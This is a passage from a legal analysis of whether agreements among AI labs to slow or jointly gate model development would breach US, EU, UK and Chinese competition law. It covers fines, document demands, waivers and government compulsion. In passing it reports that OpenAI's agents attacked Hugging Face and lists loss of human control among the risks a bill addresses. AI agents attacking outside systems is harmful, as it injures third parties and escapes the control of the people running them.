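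The plaintiffs also argue that the discussion of a waiver shows that the labs knew they were coordinating. Amodei's request for a waiver may show that he thought an agreement would be risky, but it may also show that he was waiting for permission before making one. Altman's refusal to wait helps the plaintiffs more, although "providing this confidence" could refer to steps that OpenAI would take alone.

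Other evidence suggests that the labs acted separately. Holland & Knight notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it had its own reason to slow down. If OpenAI had already agreed on a common pace with its rivals, it would also have had less reason to complain in November about not knowing their safety standards. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large training run to January could help the plaintiffs, but only if they can connect it to a promise from another lab.

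### What did the subscribers lose?

Even if the labs agreed to slow down, the subscribers would have to show that they lost money or property as a result. They claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani quotes their argument that an agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. A court might accept that this describes harm to competition, but the argument does not establish how much any subscriber lost.

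If a subscription costs $20 a month, a subscriber paid about $4 in the six days between the essay and the lawsuit. To recover any of it, she would need evidence that the agreement had delayed a better model during that time, and an estimate of how much more that model would have been worth to her. The possible loss grows if the alleged slowdown continues, but so does the number of other explanations for a late model.

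The request for an injunction is easier to support, because federal law lets plaintiffs seek one against a threatened loss. They must still show that the threat is real. LSL addressed a different legal question, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may count against them because it shows how reluctant a court can be to assume that a product nobody has developed would have reached the market.

### Condemn the agreement or weigh its benefits?

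If the plaintiffs proved a pacing agreement, the judge would first have to decide whether it was a naked restriction. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow development with joint investment in safety research that lets each lab set its own timetable. A cap on training without a joint project is closer to the collective promise, so a court might condemn it outright.

The labs would reply that courts should condemn outright only practices they know to be harmful, and that no court has experience with a pact to slow AI development. But good intentions would not necessarily protect them. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Supreme Court condemned the boycott outright.

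In a full assessment, which American courts call the rule of reason, the plaintiffs must first show substantial harm to competition. The labs may then point to a competitive benefit, and the plaintiffs can answer that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved it. Courts would probably assess a shared safety test this way, as they usually do with joint product standards. The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act also guarantees a rule-of-reason assessment for certain joint research and standard-setting, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial for pacing agreements.

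Even under the rule of reason, not every safety argument counts. The labs could argue that extra testing makes their models more reliable and so more attractive to customers, but not that competition makes AI dangerous, because the Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in the engineers' case. The Buist plaintiffs likewise argue that competitors may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The labs would therefore find it hard to rely on the benefit of preventing attacks on outsiders such as Hugging Face, although this may be the best reason for slowing down.

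The plaintiffs could also name less restrictive measures that labs have already taken on their own, such as admitting embedded evaluators or waiting before using a new model to build the next one. The labs would have to explain why those measures were not enough without a promise from their rivals.

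## What can an authority do to a lab based in another country?

A foreign competition authority can apply its law to a lab in San Francisco, but it can't search the lab's offices or take money from its American bank account. To make the lab hand over documents, pay a fine or abandon an agreement, the authority usually needs something on its own territory to act against, such as a subsidiary or payments from local customers. The leading American labs have both in the EU and the UK, but most have little or nothing in China.

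### Who would start a case?

An authority can open a case on its own initiative, and it would hardly need an informer if the labs announced their pact. Competitors could still push it to act. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mistral and other European firms accused American labs of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, answered Amodei's essay with "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*.

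These were public statements. To lodge a formal complaint, a company must show the Commission that the agreement threatens its own legitimate interests. Mistral might find that hard if only its American rivals slowed down, because it would gain time to catch up. It would have a stronger complaint about the common-threshold agreement if customers started demanding a safety certificate that smaller developers could not afford. Businesses waiting for better models would be more natural complainants against the pacing agreement. Customers can also sue on their own, as the plaintiffs in Buist did in California.

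Authorities may also get evidence from the labs themselves, because they offer immunity to the first member that reports a cartel. Mercedes-Benz, formerly Daimler, has avoided fines this way in two cases about environmental performance, one on diesel emissions and one on recycling old cars. The recycling case also led to the leading British ruling on documents held abroad.

### Getting documents from a foreign parent

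In March 2022 the CMA began investigating carmakers over the recycling of scrapped vehicles. It sent notices demanding documents from the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen and from their German parents. BMW's subsidiary replied that it had no access to the parent's files. The parent refused to answer, arguing that the CMA had no power over it and that cooperating might breach data protection law. In December 2022 the CMA fined BMW £30,000, plus £15,000 for each day until it complied. BMW appealed, and Volkswagen separately challenged the notice it had received.

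In February 2023, the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal, sitting together, ruled for the carmakers. They called the CMA's reading of its powers "aggressively extraterritorial" and held that the CMA could demand documents only from companies with a connection to UK territory.

The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling in *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024) on two grounds. The first was that Parliament had applied the prohibition to foreign companies, so it must have intended the CMA to be able to investigate them. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, conspirators could organise a cartel from abroad and be largely immune from investigation. The second was that a corporate group is one economic unit, as in Dyestuffs, so a notice to a British subsidiary covers documents anywhere in the group. Having no legal power over its parent does not excuse the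 subsidiary from complying.

Practical difficulties remained after the ruling. The CMA accepted that a surprise inspection abroad was "out of the question" and that penalising an uncooperative foreign company could be difficult. The European Commission had described the same problem to an OECD forum in 2018, saying it had so far refrained from enforcing procedural fines on companies outside the European Economic Area. Instead, it often asks a European subsidiary for the whole group's information.

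BMW and Volkswagen withdrew their Supreme Court appeals in June 2025, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cut BMW's penalty for withholding documents to zero as part of the company's settlement, according to the CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*. By then the carmakers had admitted the main infringement. The CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case* lists fines of £11.1 million for BMW and £14.8 million for Volkswagen, out of a total of £77.7 million. Among other things, the companies had agreed not to advertise that their cars were more recyclable than the law required, to "avoid a competitive race".

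Since January 2025, the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has expressly allowed the CMA to demand documents held abroad. The CMA can send a notice to a foreign company that is under investigation or has a UK connection, such as doing business in the UK. An American lab suspected of joining an unlawful agreement would therefore have to respond even if it had no British office. Under this provision, an outside evaluator that merely held the lab's test results would have to respond only if it had a UK connection of its own.

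The Act also raised the penalties for refusing, a change that Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* describes as giving the CMA penalties that match its powers. The fixed penalty can now reach 1% of worldwide turnover. For a lab with €50 billion of turnover, the maximum is €500 million, compared with the £30,000 that BMW faced.

### Delivering a decision

A foreign lab can't avoid a decision by refusing to accept delivery of it. In the Dyestuffs case, ICI complained that the Commission had served the decision on one of its subsidiaries in the Community. The European Court of Justice rejected the complaint because ICI knew what the decision said and had challenged it in time. The UK's 2024 Act lets the CMA serve notices by post or email, or by leaving them at a place where a foreign company does business in the UK.

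Authorities can also address a decision to a foreign parent. The CMA's recycling decision named Ford Motor Company and General Motors in the United States, as well as their subsidiaries. General Motors had already sold its British business, Vauxhall, but was liable for the years it had owned it.

### How large are the penalties?

The maximum penalties vary widely, and only some of the laws punish individuals.

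| Legal system | Maximum fine for a company | Penalties for individuals | Private damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10% of worldwide turnover | None under EU law | Actual loss |
| UK | 10% of worldwide turnover | Up to five years in prison for some cartels, and a ban on serving as a director | Actual loss |
| China | Usually 10% of the previous year's sales, or 5 million yuan if there were none | Fines of up to 1 million yuan | Actual loss |
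| United States | $100 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is more | Up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine | Three times the loss |

In especially serious cases, China's SAMR can multiply a fine by two to five. The Anti-Monopoly Law does not specify whether the "sales" used to calculate a fine are worldwide or Chinese, but the authorities have used Chinese sales in prominent cases. Alibaba's 2021 fine, for example, was 4% of its sales in China.

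The American prison terms are the harshest penalties in the table. But the Justice Department mostly reserves criminal charges for price-fixing, bid-rigging and market division, so prosecuting a published safety agreement would be unusual.

### A worked EU fine

Suppose a lab has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, including €4 billion of relevant sales in Europe, and takes part in an unlawful pacing agreement for two years. The Commission would use its 2006 fining guidelines:

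1. It multiplies the lab's relevant annual sales by a percentage for gravity and by the number of years. The percentage can be anything up to 30%, as the European Commission (2011) explains in a summary. At 15%, the result is €4 billion × 0.15 × 2, or €1.2 billion.
2. It adds an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, which Competition Policy International's *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* describes as part of the basic amount. At 15%, this is €600 million and brings the total to €1.8 billion.
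3. It adjusts the total for aggravating or mitigating circumstances and for any cooperation. This example assumes no adjustment.
4. It checks the result against the legal maximum of 10% of the company's total turnover in the previous business year. *Boeteregeling voor misbruik van monopoliepositie vernieuwd*, a Dutch site's copy of the Commission's questions and answers, notes that the guidelines did not change this cap. Here it is €5 billion, so the fine remains €1.8 billion.

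Even with the highest percentages in the first two steps, the fine would be €3.4 billion. At 15%, the cap would reduce the fine only if the infringement lasted more than seven years. The cap depends on the turnover of the whole corporate group, so for DeepMind the Commission would include Google's advertising revenue.

The guidelines leave the Commission a lot of discretion. In the diesel emissions case, it gave the carmakers an extra reduction in their fines because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Labs could ask for similar treatment in the first AI safety case, but labs in a second case would probably not get it.

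### Which sales count?

The guidelines count sales in Europe to which the infringement "directly or indirectly relates", as quoted in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU judgment confirms potential of high cartel fines* (2015). The EU's highest court applied this rule to components in the case of InnoLux, a Taiwanese member of the LCD panel cartel. InnoLux built some of its panels into finished products outside Europe, then sold those products to independent buyers in Europe. It argued that these sales did not relate to the cartel because the cartel concerned panels.

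The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the €288 million fine imposed on InnoLux* (2015) reports that the judges allowed the Commission to count finished products when setting the fine. The Commission could count only the value of the panels inside them, according to Agence Europe's *Court upholds InnoLux fine* (2015). The Commission had left out panels that InnoLux sold to unrelated manufacturers outside Europe, even if those panels later reached European customers.

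If Google builds its Gemini model into office software and sells it in Germany, the Commission could count the part of the price that pays for the model when setting a fine. That part may be hard to estimate when the customer pays one price for email, storage and AI together. If an unrelated American software company buys access to the model and sells its own product in Germany, the method used in the InnoLux LCD case would leave that sale out. *Calculating the Cartel Fine*, an article in World Competition, warns that this method could lead to excessive fines and to authorities in two countries penalising the same sale.

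An unreleased model has no sales, and the labs could argue that a pact about future models does not relate to their sales of existing ones. The Commission would answer that the pact protects those sales, because customers keep paying for an older model when no rival offers a better one. The diesel case supports this answer. The Commission based those fines on sales of cars with the existing cleaning technology, since it could not value the better systems that the companies had agreed not to offer.

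The choice of year also matters because AI revenue grows quickly. The Commission normally uses sales from the last full business year of the infringement. If the lab's relevant sales in that year had been €2 billion, the fine in the worked example would be €900 million.

If a company has no European sales, such as a Chinese lab in the summit variant, the Commission can instead work out the company's share of sales in a wider area, such as the world, and apply that share to the cartel members' combined sales in Europe. It did this in the power transformers case for Japanese companies that had agreed to stay out of Europe, and the Court upheld the method in the Toshiba judgment.

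### Collecting the money and ending the agreement

Under the EU treaty, the Commission can enforce a fine through the national courts of member states. If a lab refused to pay, the Commission could pursue a European subsidiary that was also liable under the decision, or seek payments that European customers owed the lab. American courts would be of little help, because they traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, and California's statute on foreign money judgments excludes fines. The Commission would therefore find it very hard to collect from a lab with no assets or customers in Europe.

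An order to end the agreement may matter more to the labs than the fine. Under Article 101, an unlawful agreement is void, so no lab could enforce it against a rival in an EU court. The Commission can also order the labs to stop following it, and the CMA can ask a court to enforce a similar direction. If a lab delays, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the lab in the worked example, the maximum would be about €6.8 million a day. *The EU Commission powers in competition* (Guluzada, 2018) describes this penalty for companies that break binding commitments.

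The labs could comply with an order against the common-threshold agreement by each making their own decisions about releases in Europe, while still observing the agreement elsewhere. They cannot limit a training cap to some regions, so an EU order against the pacing agreement could end it worldwide. The order would not force any lab to train faster, since each could still choose to go slowly for its own reasons.

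### Claims for damages in Europe

European customers can sue for their actual losses in national courts. If the Commission has already found an infringement, courts in the EU must accept that finding, and the customer has to prove only what it lost. Customers may not need to sue in America. In Sumal (2021), a customer that had bought trucks from a manufacturer's Spanish subsidiary sued the subsidiary over a cartel in which the parent had taken part. The EU's highest court held that a victim may sue a subsidiary if it belongs to the same economic unit as the parent. A company in Lyon could therefore sue the Irish subsidiary that sells it a lab's model.

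In the UK, a representative can sue for a whole class of customers, who are included unless they opt out. The first such claim to reach a full trial, against the telecoms company BT, failed because the Competition Appeal Tribunal did not consider BT's prices unfair, according to Mondaq's *With permission to appeal denied, failure of first UK collective proceedings*. But in October 2025, the tribunal ruled against Apple in a claim worth up to about £1.5 billion. Both cases concerned abuse of a dominant position by one company, so neither shows how a court would value a delay that several labs agreed on.

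British claimants may also have less time to sue. Under EU case law, the limitation period cannot start until the infringement has ended, but British courts have declined to follow that rule. The UK Supreme Court (2025) refused to hear an appeal on the point.

In both systems, proving the loss from a delayed model would be the main obstacle, as it may be for the subscribers in Buist.

### Who has leverage over the American labs?

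The EU has the most leverage of any foreign authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have subsidiaries in Dublin, and a lab that earns billions of euros a year in Europe has a strong reason to pay a fine and stay. But European businesses also depend on the labs' models. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models worldwide after a US government order barred foreigners from using them, and the Commission called for greater technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who doubts that Europe can develop comparable models. This dependence might make the Commission reluctant to provoke a lab into leaving, but the Commission would still have the power to collect a fine from a lab that stays.

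The UK is a smaller market than the EU, so a fine based on British sales would usually be lower. Slaughter and May's *European Commission and CMA issue fines in end-of-life vehicles recycling cartel settlements* reports that the Commission's fines in the recycling case came to about €458 million, several times the British total. But the CMA can inspect offices and question staff in London, so it might be better placed than the Commission to find out what the labs had done under a pact that included DeepMind.

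American authorities have similar leverage over a French lab with customers in the United States, and they can also threaten its executives with prison. In 2014 Germany extradited an Italian businessman, Romano Pisciotti, to face American charges over a marine hose cartel. A Chinese lab would have much less to fear if it had no American business and its executives didn't travel to countries that cooperate with the United States.

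China can put more pressure on some American labs than on others. If a lab has no sales there, SAMR can ordinarily fine it at most 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000, and would have no obvious way to collect the money. Google is more exposed because it has staff in China and sells advertising to Chinese exporters. SAMR opened an antitrust investigation into the company in February 2025 and reportedly dropped it that September. Elon Musk is exposed in a different way because he also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. But Tesla is a separate company from SpaceX, so SAMR could not simply fine it for what SpaceXAI had agreed to.

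## Would an antitrust waiver from one government protect the labs elsewhere?

An American waiver would change only American law. The European Commission, the CMA and SAMR could still investigate the agreement, and European customers could still sue at home. The labs would need separate clearance from each government whose law applies. Oil companies once obtained clearance from both Washington and Brussels, but that was for a scheme that governments had created by treaty.

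### What Amodei asked of Washington

Amodei's plan calls for coordination among labs in all democratic countries, but he asked only the American government to relax its antitrust law. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wanted governments to permit safety conversations between rival labs without having to join them.

Other accounts describe a broader request. The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that the waivers would let American companies coordinate and set safety standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Permission to hold safety conversations would cover the threat-sharing agreement and perhaps the drafting of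 a common test, but it would not clearly cover a promise to obey a cap on training.

### The Banks-Schiff bill

Two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, had already introduced a bill on 23 July 2026. Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) presented it as a "narrowly tailored" safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defences. However, the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) also protects agreements to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI. All three running examples could qualify, under several conditions:

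- The labs must act almost exclusively to reduce a listed security risk. The list includes theft of models by countries such as China, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and self-improving AI that makes these dangers more likely.
- Before a joint delay begins, the labs must give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They do not have to wait for approval.
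- If somebody sues, the labs must prove their good faith and their exclusive purpose.
- The Attorney General can still obtain an injunction by showing that the arrangement is likely to increase security risks overall.

The second condition is easy to meet, but the first could be hard for a pacing agreement to meet. A plaintiff could cite Amodei's remark about not sacrificing commercial advantage as evidence that the labs also wanted to protect their market positions.

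The bill applies to federal antitrust law and to state laws consistent with it. Its definition of eligible parties comes from a 2015 cybersecurity statute, which covers private companies but excludes foreign powers. The French lab in the summit variant could therefore probably use the defence in an American court, while the Chinese lab would have to show that its government did not direct and control it. The bill would not protect either lab from its own country's competition law.

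The Justice Department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only in deciding whether to seek an injunction. But the labs would have their own copies, and the Commission could demand one through a European subsidiary and learn from it exactly what the labs had agreed to restrict.

PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) shows that the Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee. According to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), the House version had nine cosponsors, five of them Republicans. Neither bill had come to a vote by the end of July, so neither protected any lab yet.

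### What American officials think

Current and former antitrust officials mostly doubt that the labs need an exemption, according to an article on Mondaq. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading labs from new competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI.

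Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more inviting, offering a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. He also denied that labs have to coordinate to make safe products.

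This is reassuring about the threat-sharing agreement. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the FTC said companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. That statement did not cover competitors' release dates or the pace of their research. Officials who think ordinary antitrust law can accommodate safety cooperation have not necessarily endorsed a cap on training.

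Most of the outside experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a statutory exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One respondent warned that agencies may have no power to excuse harm to competition on safety grounds, given the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers' association. If that is right, guidance could clarify existing law, but Congress would have to change the law to protect a pacing agreement that a court considered a naked restraint.

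### What a business review letter binds

The labs could also ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter, which states whether the division currently intends to challenge a plan. Under the department's rules, the division can still sue later if it decides the public interest requires it. According to the same rules, it has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had cleared this way when the companies had disclosed everything.

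A letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Even if the labs had held one in September, the subscribers in Buist could still have sued them. According to Mondaq, courts can treat agency guidance as persuasive but do not have to follow it. Just Security says that getting a letter often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

The division can also withdraw a letter. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, report that the division relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 with an open invitation to companies. On 5 August it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote at company meetings. That letter had lasted 39 years, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that letters are short-lived. But labs planning a multi-year training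 limit could not assume that the division's view would last as long as their agreement.

### Why American permission does not bind Europe

The American producers in Wood Pulp had a statutory exemption, which is stronger protection than a letter. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 lets American exporters form associations and agree on export prices, as long as they do not restrain trade within the United States or the exports of American competitors. The producers argued that the Commission was interfering with American policy by punishing what Congress had allowed.

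The European Court of Justice held in 1988 that the American and European laws did not conflict. The American statute exempted export cartels but did not require anyone to form one, so the producers could have obeyed both laws by competing with one another in Europe. The Court also noted that the American authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them.

This reasoning applies to an AI waiver. If Congress allowed the labs to cap their training, they could still comply with Article 101 by not capping it. An order from the US government would raise a different question, because the labs might be unable to obey it and still comply with Article 101.

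The Commission took the same approach to the American Natural Soda Ash Corporation (ANSAC), an export association that six American producers of soda ash, a raw material for glass, had set up under the 1918 Act. The producers asked the Commission to approve their plan to sell jointly in Europe, arguing that they needed to combine to challenge the two dominant suppliers, Solvay and ICI. The Commission refused in December 1990 because it thought the producers could sell there separately, so the benefits of more American soda ash did not depend on a joint sales agreement.

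ANSAC kept its American exemption and continued selling jointly in other countries. In 2008 it admitted breaking South African competition law and agreed to pay a penalty.

The ANSAC decision is more worrying for the labs than Wood Pulp. The soda ash producers had disclosed their plan and offered a plausible competitive benefit, but the Commission asked whether they could achieve it without the restriction. It would probably ask why each lab could not test its own models or slow down alone. The labs would answer that a careful lab loses customers to faster rivals. This is a stronger argument than the soda ash producers had, although the Commission might reply that governments should solve the problem by regulating every lab.

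### Is there anyone to ask in Europe?

Constantin's article claims that Europe has "nobody to ask" for a waiver, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Until then, companies could notify an agreement to the European Commission and receive a binding decision that it qualified for the exception in what is now Article 101(3). An agreement qualifies if it brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

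That exception still exists, but companies now must judge for themselves whether they qualify. The Commission can fine the labs if they judge wrongly. Constantin is therefore right that the labs can't apply for a binding exemption, but they could still approach the Commission, which can respond in several ways.

The European Commission could issue an informal guidance letter. Since 2022 it has been more willing to issue them to companies whose plans raise new or unresolved questions. In July 2025 it issued two, covering a plan by carmakers to negotiate patent licences together and cooperation between port operators over electric container-handling equipment. A guidance letter does not bind courts, and the Commission can reconsider its view, but the Commission would find it hard to justify fining a lab for following its advice in good faith.

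The Commission has acted faster in an emergency. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers. The companies wanted to coordinate production and stocks so that hospitals did not run out of essential medicines. The Commission accepted temporary cooperation that was open to other manufacturers and excluded discussions of prices. The threat-sharing agreement could take a similar form. A pacing agreement would be harder to justify this way because the drug makers were cooperating to supply more of their products, while the labs would be agreeing to slow down.

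The Commission's most powerful option is a finding of inapplicability. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the law that ended individual exemptions, lets it declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires it. National courts may not contradict the finding, so a company in Lyon could not win damages in a French court by arguing that the agreement was unlawful. But the Commission acts on its own initiative, so the labs could only suggest that it use the power. The Commission had never used the power by the time it reviewed the regulation in 2024, and it is unclear whether the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, would want to use it first for AI.

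Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, technical standards normally fall outside Article 101 if anyone can take part in writing them, the procedure is transparent, access is fair and nobody has to comply. Constantin's claim that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards between competitors covers sustainability is therefore too narrow. The labs could write a safety test under those rules, but the common-threshold agreement would not meet the condition that nobody has to comply, because the labs promise not to release a model that fails the test. They would then need to show that the agreement did not restrict competition or that it qualified for the exception.

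British ministers can come closer to granting a waiver. Under the Competition Act 1998, they may exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets cooperate on food supplies during the pandemic. A similar order could protect all three running examples from the prohibition in the UK, but it would not bind the Commission.

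### How oil companies obtained clearance on both sides of the Atlantic

After the oil embargo of 1973 and 1974, a group of industrial countries signed a treaty on sharing oil in an emergency and set up the International Energy Agency to run the system. If supplies to one or more members fell by at least 7%, governments would reduce demand, use their reserves and share the remaining oil.

The agency had no oil or tankers, so it needed companies such as Exxon, Shell and BP to redirect their cargoes. To plan this, the companies had to provide information about their supplies and consult one another on who would deliver what. In normal times, this consultation between competitors could look like a way to divide the market.

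In the United States, the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gave oil companies a defence in cases under federal antitrust law or similar state law if they had acted under a voluntary agreement that the government had approved. The Act provided for official supervision of meetings and for records of what the companies discussed. A company had to prove that it met the conditions, and it lost the defence if it acted in order to injure competition.

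This defence had no force in Europe, so the companies also needed an exemption from the Commission. The Commission exempted their participation in the sharing system in December 1983, under the treaty exception now in Article 101(3), and renewed the exemption in 1994. It thereby accepted that the cooperation could restrict competition and that its benefits justified this. Exemptions then ran for a fixed period and could carry conditions, so the Commission kept some control.

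The two clearances let the companies prepare without having to choose between the agency's rules and competition law. But the precedent has not been fully tested, because the agency rehearsed the sharing system but never fully activated it while the exemptions were in force. No court had to decide whether a company had exceeded its permission during a real shortage, for example by using the consultations to protect its market share.

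### Could an AI agreement obtain the same treatment?

The oil companies had a treaty behind them. The American and most European governments had already decided that the companies should cooperate, and the European Commission took part in the agency's work. The authorities were helping to carry out a public policy, whereas the AI labs would be asking them to approve a private one. The sharing system was also for emergencies, and customers on both sides of the Atlantic could expect it to help them in a shortage.

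| What helped the oil companies | Threat-sharing agreement | Common-threshold agreement | Pacing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments had set up the scheme by treaty | No | No | No |
| It restricted competition only in an emergency | The labs could limit it to serious risks | No, it covers every release | No, unless the limit applies only after an incident |
| Customers in each territory stood to gain | Yes, from safer models | Yes, if the test identifies dangerous models | Disputed |
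| Officials could supervise the companies | Yes, by reviewing the warnings | Yes, by reviewing the tests | Yes, with access to training plans |

The labs can arrange for supervision themselves, and embedded evaluators might help, but the labs cannot make a treaty. The Paris Call lacks American government support, and the White House Accord is a voluntary arrangement between companies and one government. Neither shows that the US government and the EU jointly want the labs to limit their training.

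Delay would be another obstacle. The Commission's exemption came eight years after the American statute, and the leading labs replace their models several times a year. The Commission can move much faster when it wants companies to cooperate, as it did with the pandemic letter, but such a letter would give the labs less protection than the oil companies had.

The threat-sharing agreement has a realistic chance of parallel clearance. The Justice Department could update its 2014 statement, the Commission could send a guidance letter, and British ministers could act if the CMA objected. The common-threshold agreement would be harder to clear, but the labs could improve their chances by opening the test to smaller developers and explaining why a voluntary standard would not work.

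A pacing agreement would probably need US legislation and a finding of inapplicability from the European Commission. In the summit variant, it would also need acceptance from SAMR, China's competition regulator. The oil precedent offers no model for that because China was outside the treaty. The Commission would also have to go further than it did for the oil companies, which were to distribute a product that was already scarce, because the labs would be asking permission to delay a product they could otherwise supply.

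## Is an agreement excused if a government convened or ordered it?

A government's order can excuse companies for conduct that would otherwise break competition law, but encouragement almost never does. The American exporters in Wood Pulp might have had a defence if Congress had ordered them to form a cartel, but it had only allowed them to.

Governments can be involved in an agreement to different degrees. Officials may encourage companies to cooperate, convene a meeting, endorse the resulting agreement, formally approve it or order the companies to comply.

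| What the government does | Protection under US law | Protection under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages cooperation or convenes a meeting | None | None, though the Commission may reduce a fine |
| Endorses the result | None | None, though the Commission may reduce a fine |
| Formally approves the agreement | Only if the approval comes from an American authority with legal power to give it | Only if the approval comes from the Commission |
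| Orders the conduct | Yes for many foreign orders, if companies can obey them outside the United States | Yes if the order left no freedom to compete, but less certain if it came from outside the EU |

Under a narrow exception in the UK's Competition Act, the Chapter I prohibition does not apply to an agreement to the extent that companies make it to comply with a legal requirement that has force in the UK. A US government order would not qualify. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids officials to force companies into anticompetitive conduct. If officials do so anyway, the company has still broken the law, but SAMR can reduce the penalty under its rules if the company was passively following an order.

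### Informal approval in the United States

In 1935 and 1936, major American oil companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners in the Midwest to stop it from depressing prices. When the government prosecuted them, they replied that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. A 1933 statute had let the government exempt approved industry codes from antitrust law, but the companies had never obtained that approval for their purchases.

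The Supreme Court rejected their argument in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity, and it was not enough that officials had "winked at" the programme. The Court added that even a proper approval would have expired with the statute in June 1935.

Labs therefore could not defend a pacing agreement by showing that the President had praised it or that officials had attended their meetings. They would need a statute that let the government approve it. One possibility is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors to help provide for national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in August 2020 so that companies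 could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The threat-sharing agreement would fit the Act's purpose fairly well. A cap on training would be harder to justify as a contribution to national defence, although a government that feared losing control of a model might make that argument.

American law also has a "state action" doctrine, which has little in common with the EU defence of almost the same name. It protects private conduct from federal antitrust claims if the conduct falls under a policy that one of the fifty states has clearly adopted and actively supervises. If a California statute required labs to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next, and state officials checked that they did, the labs might be protected. A governor's support for a private agreement would not be enough to protect it.

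### When a foreign government gives the order

American law has a defence, called foreign sovereign compulsion, for companies that obeyed another government. The leading example is *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970). A refinery in New Jersey wanted to buy cheap Venezuelan crude oil, and when its suppliers cut it off, it accused them of a boycott. The suppliers showed that Venezuelan officials had forbidden them to sell to the refinery. A federal court in Delaware held that this was a complete defence, because companies in Venezuela had no choice but to obey. The judge did not examine whether Venezuelan law authorised the ban, but he noted that nothing suggested the suppliers had brought it about themselves.

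The Department of Justice and the FTC explained how they apply the defence in their 2017 guidelines on international enforcement. They will refrain from bringing a case on this ground only if it meets three conditions:

1. The foreign government compelled the conduct, and a company that refused would have faced criminal or other severe penalties.
2. The companies could carry out the order entirely within that government's own territory.
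3. The government was acting as a government, not as a participant in the market.

The agencies usually accept a foreign government's formal statement that a refusal would have led to such penalties, if it explains exactly how. It is not enough that the foreign government allowed, approved or strongly favoured the conduct. Even if the agencies accept the statement, private plaintiffs could still sue, as they could after a business review letter.

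One example in the guidelines resembles a pacing agreement. A commodity is flooding the world market, and officials in three countries urge their producers to cut output together. One government then orders its producers to do so, with substantial penalties for disobedience. Producers in the other two countries agree among themselves to make similar cuts. The agencies would accept the defence only for the producers that were ordered to cut.

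In the summit variant, suppose the Chinese government orders the Chinese lab to keep to a cap on computing power, while the US and French governments only welcome the pact. The Chinese lab would have a defence in the United States that the other five labs lacked, even though all six made the same promise.

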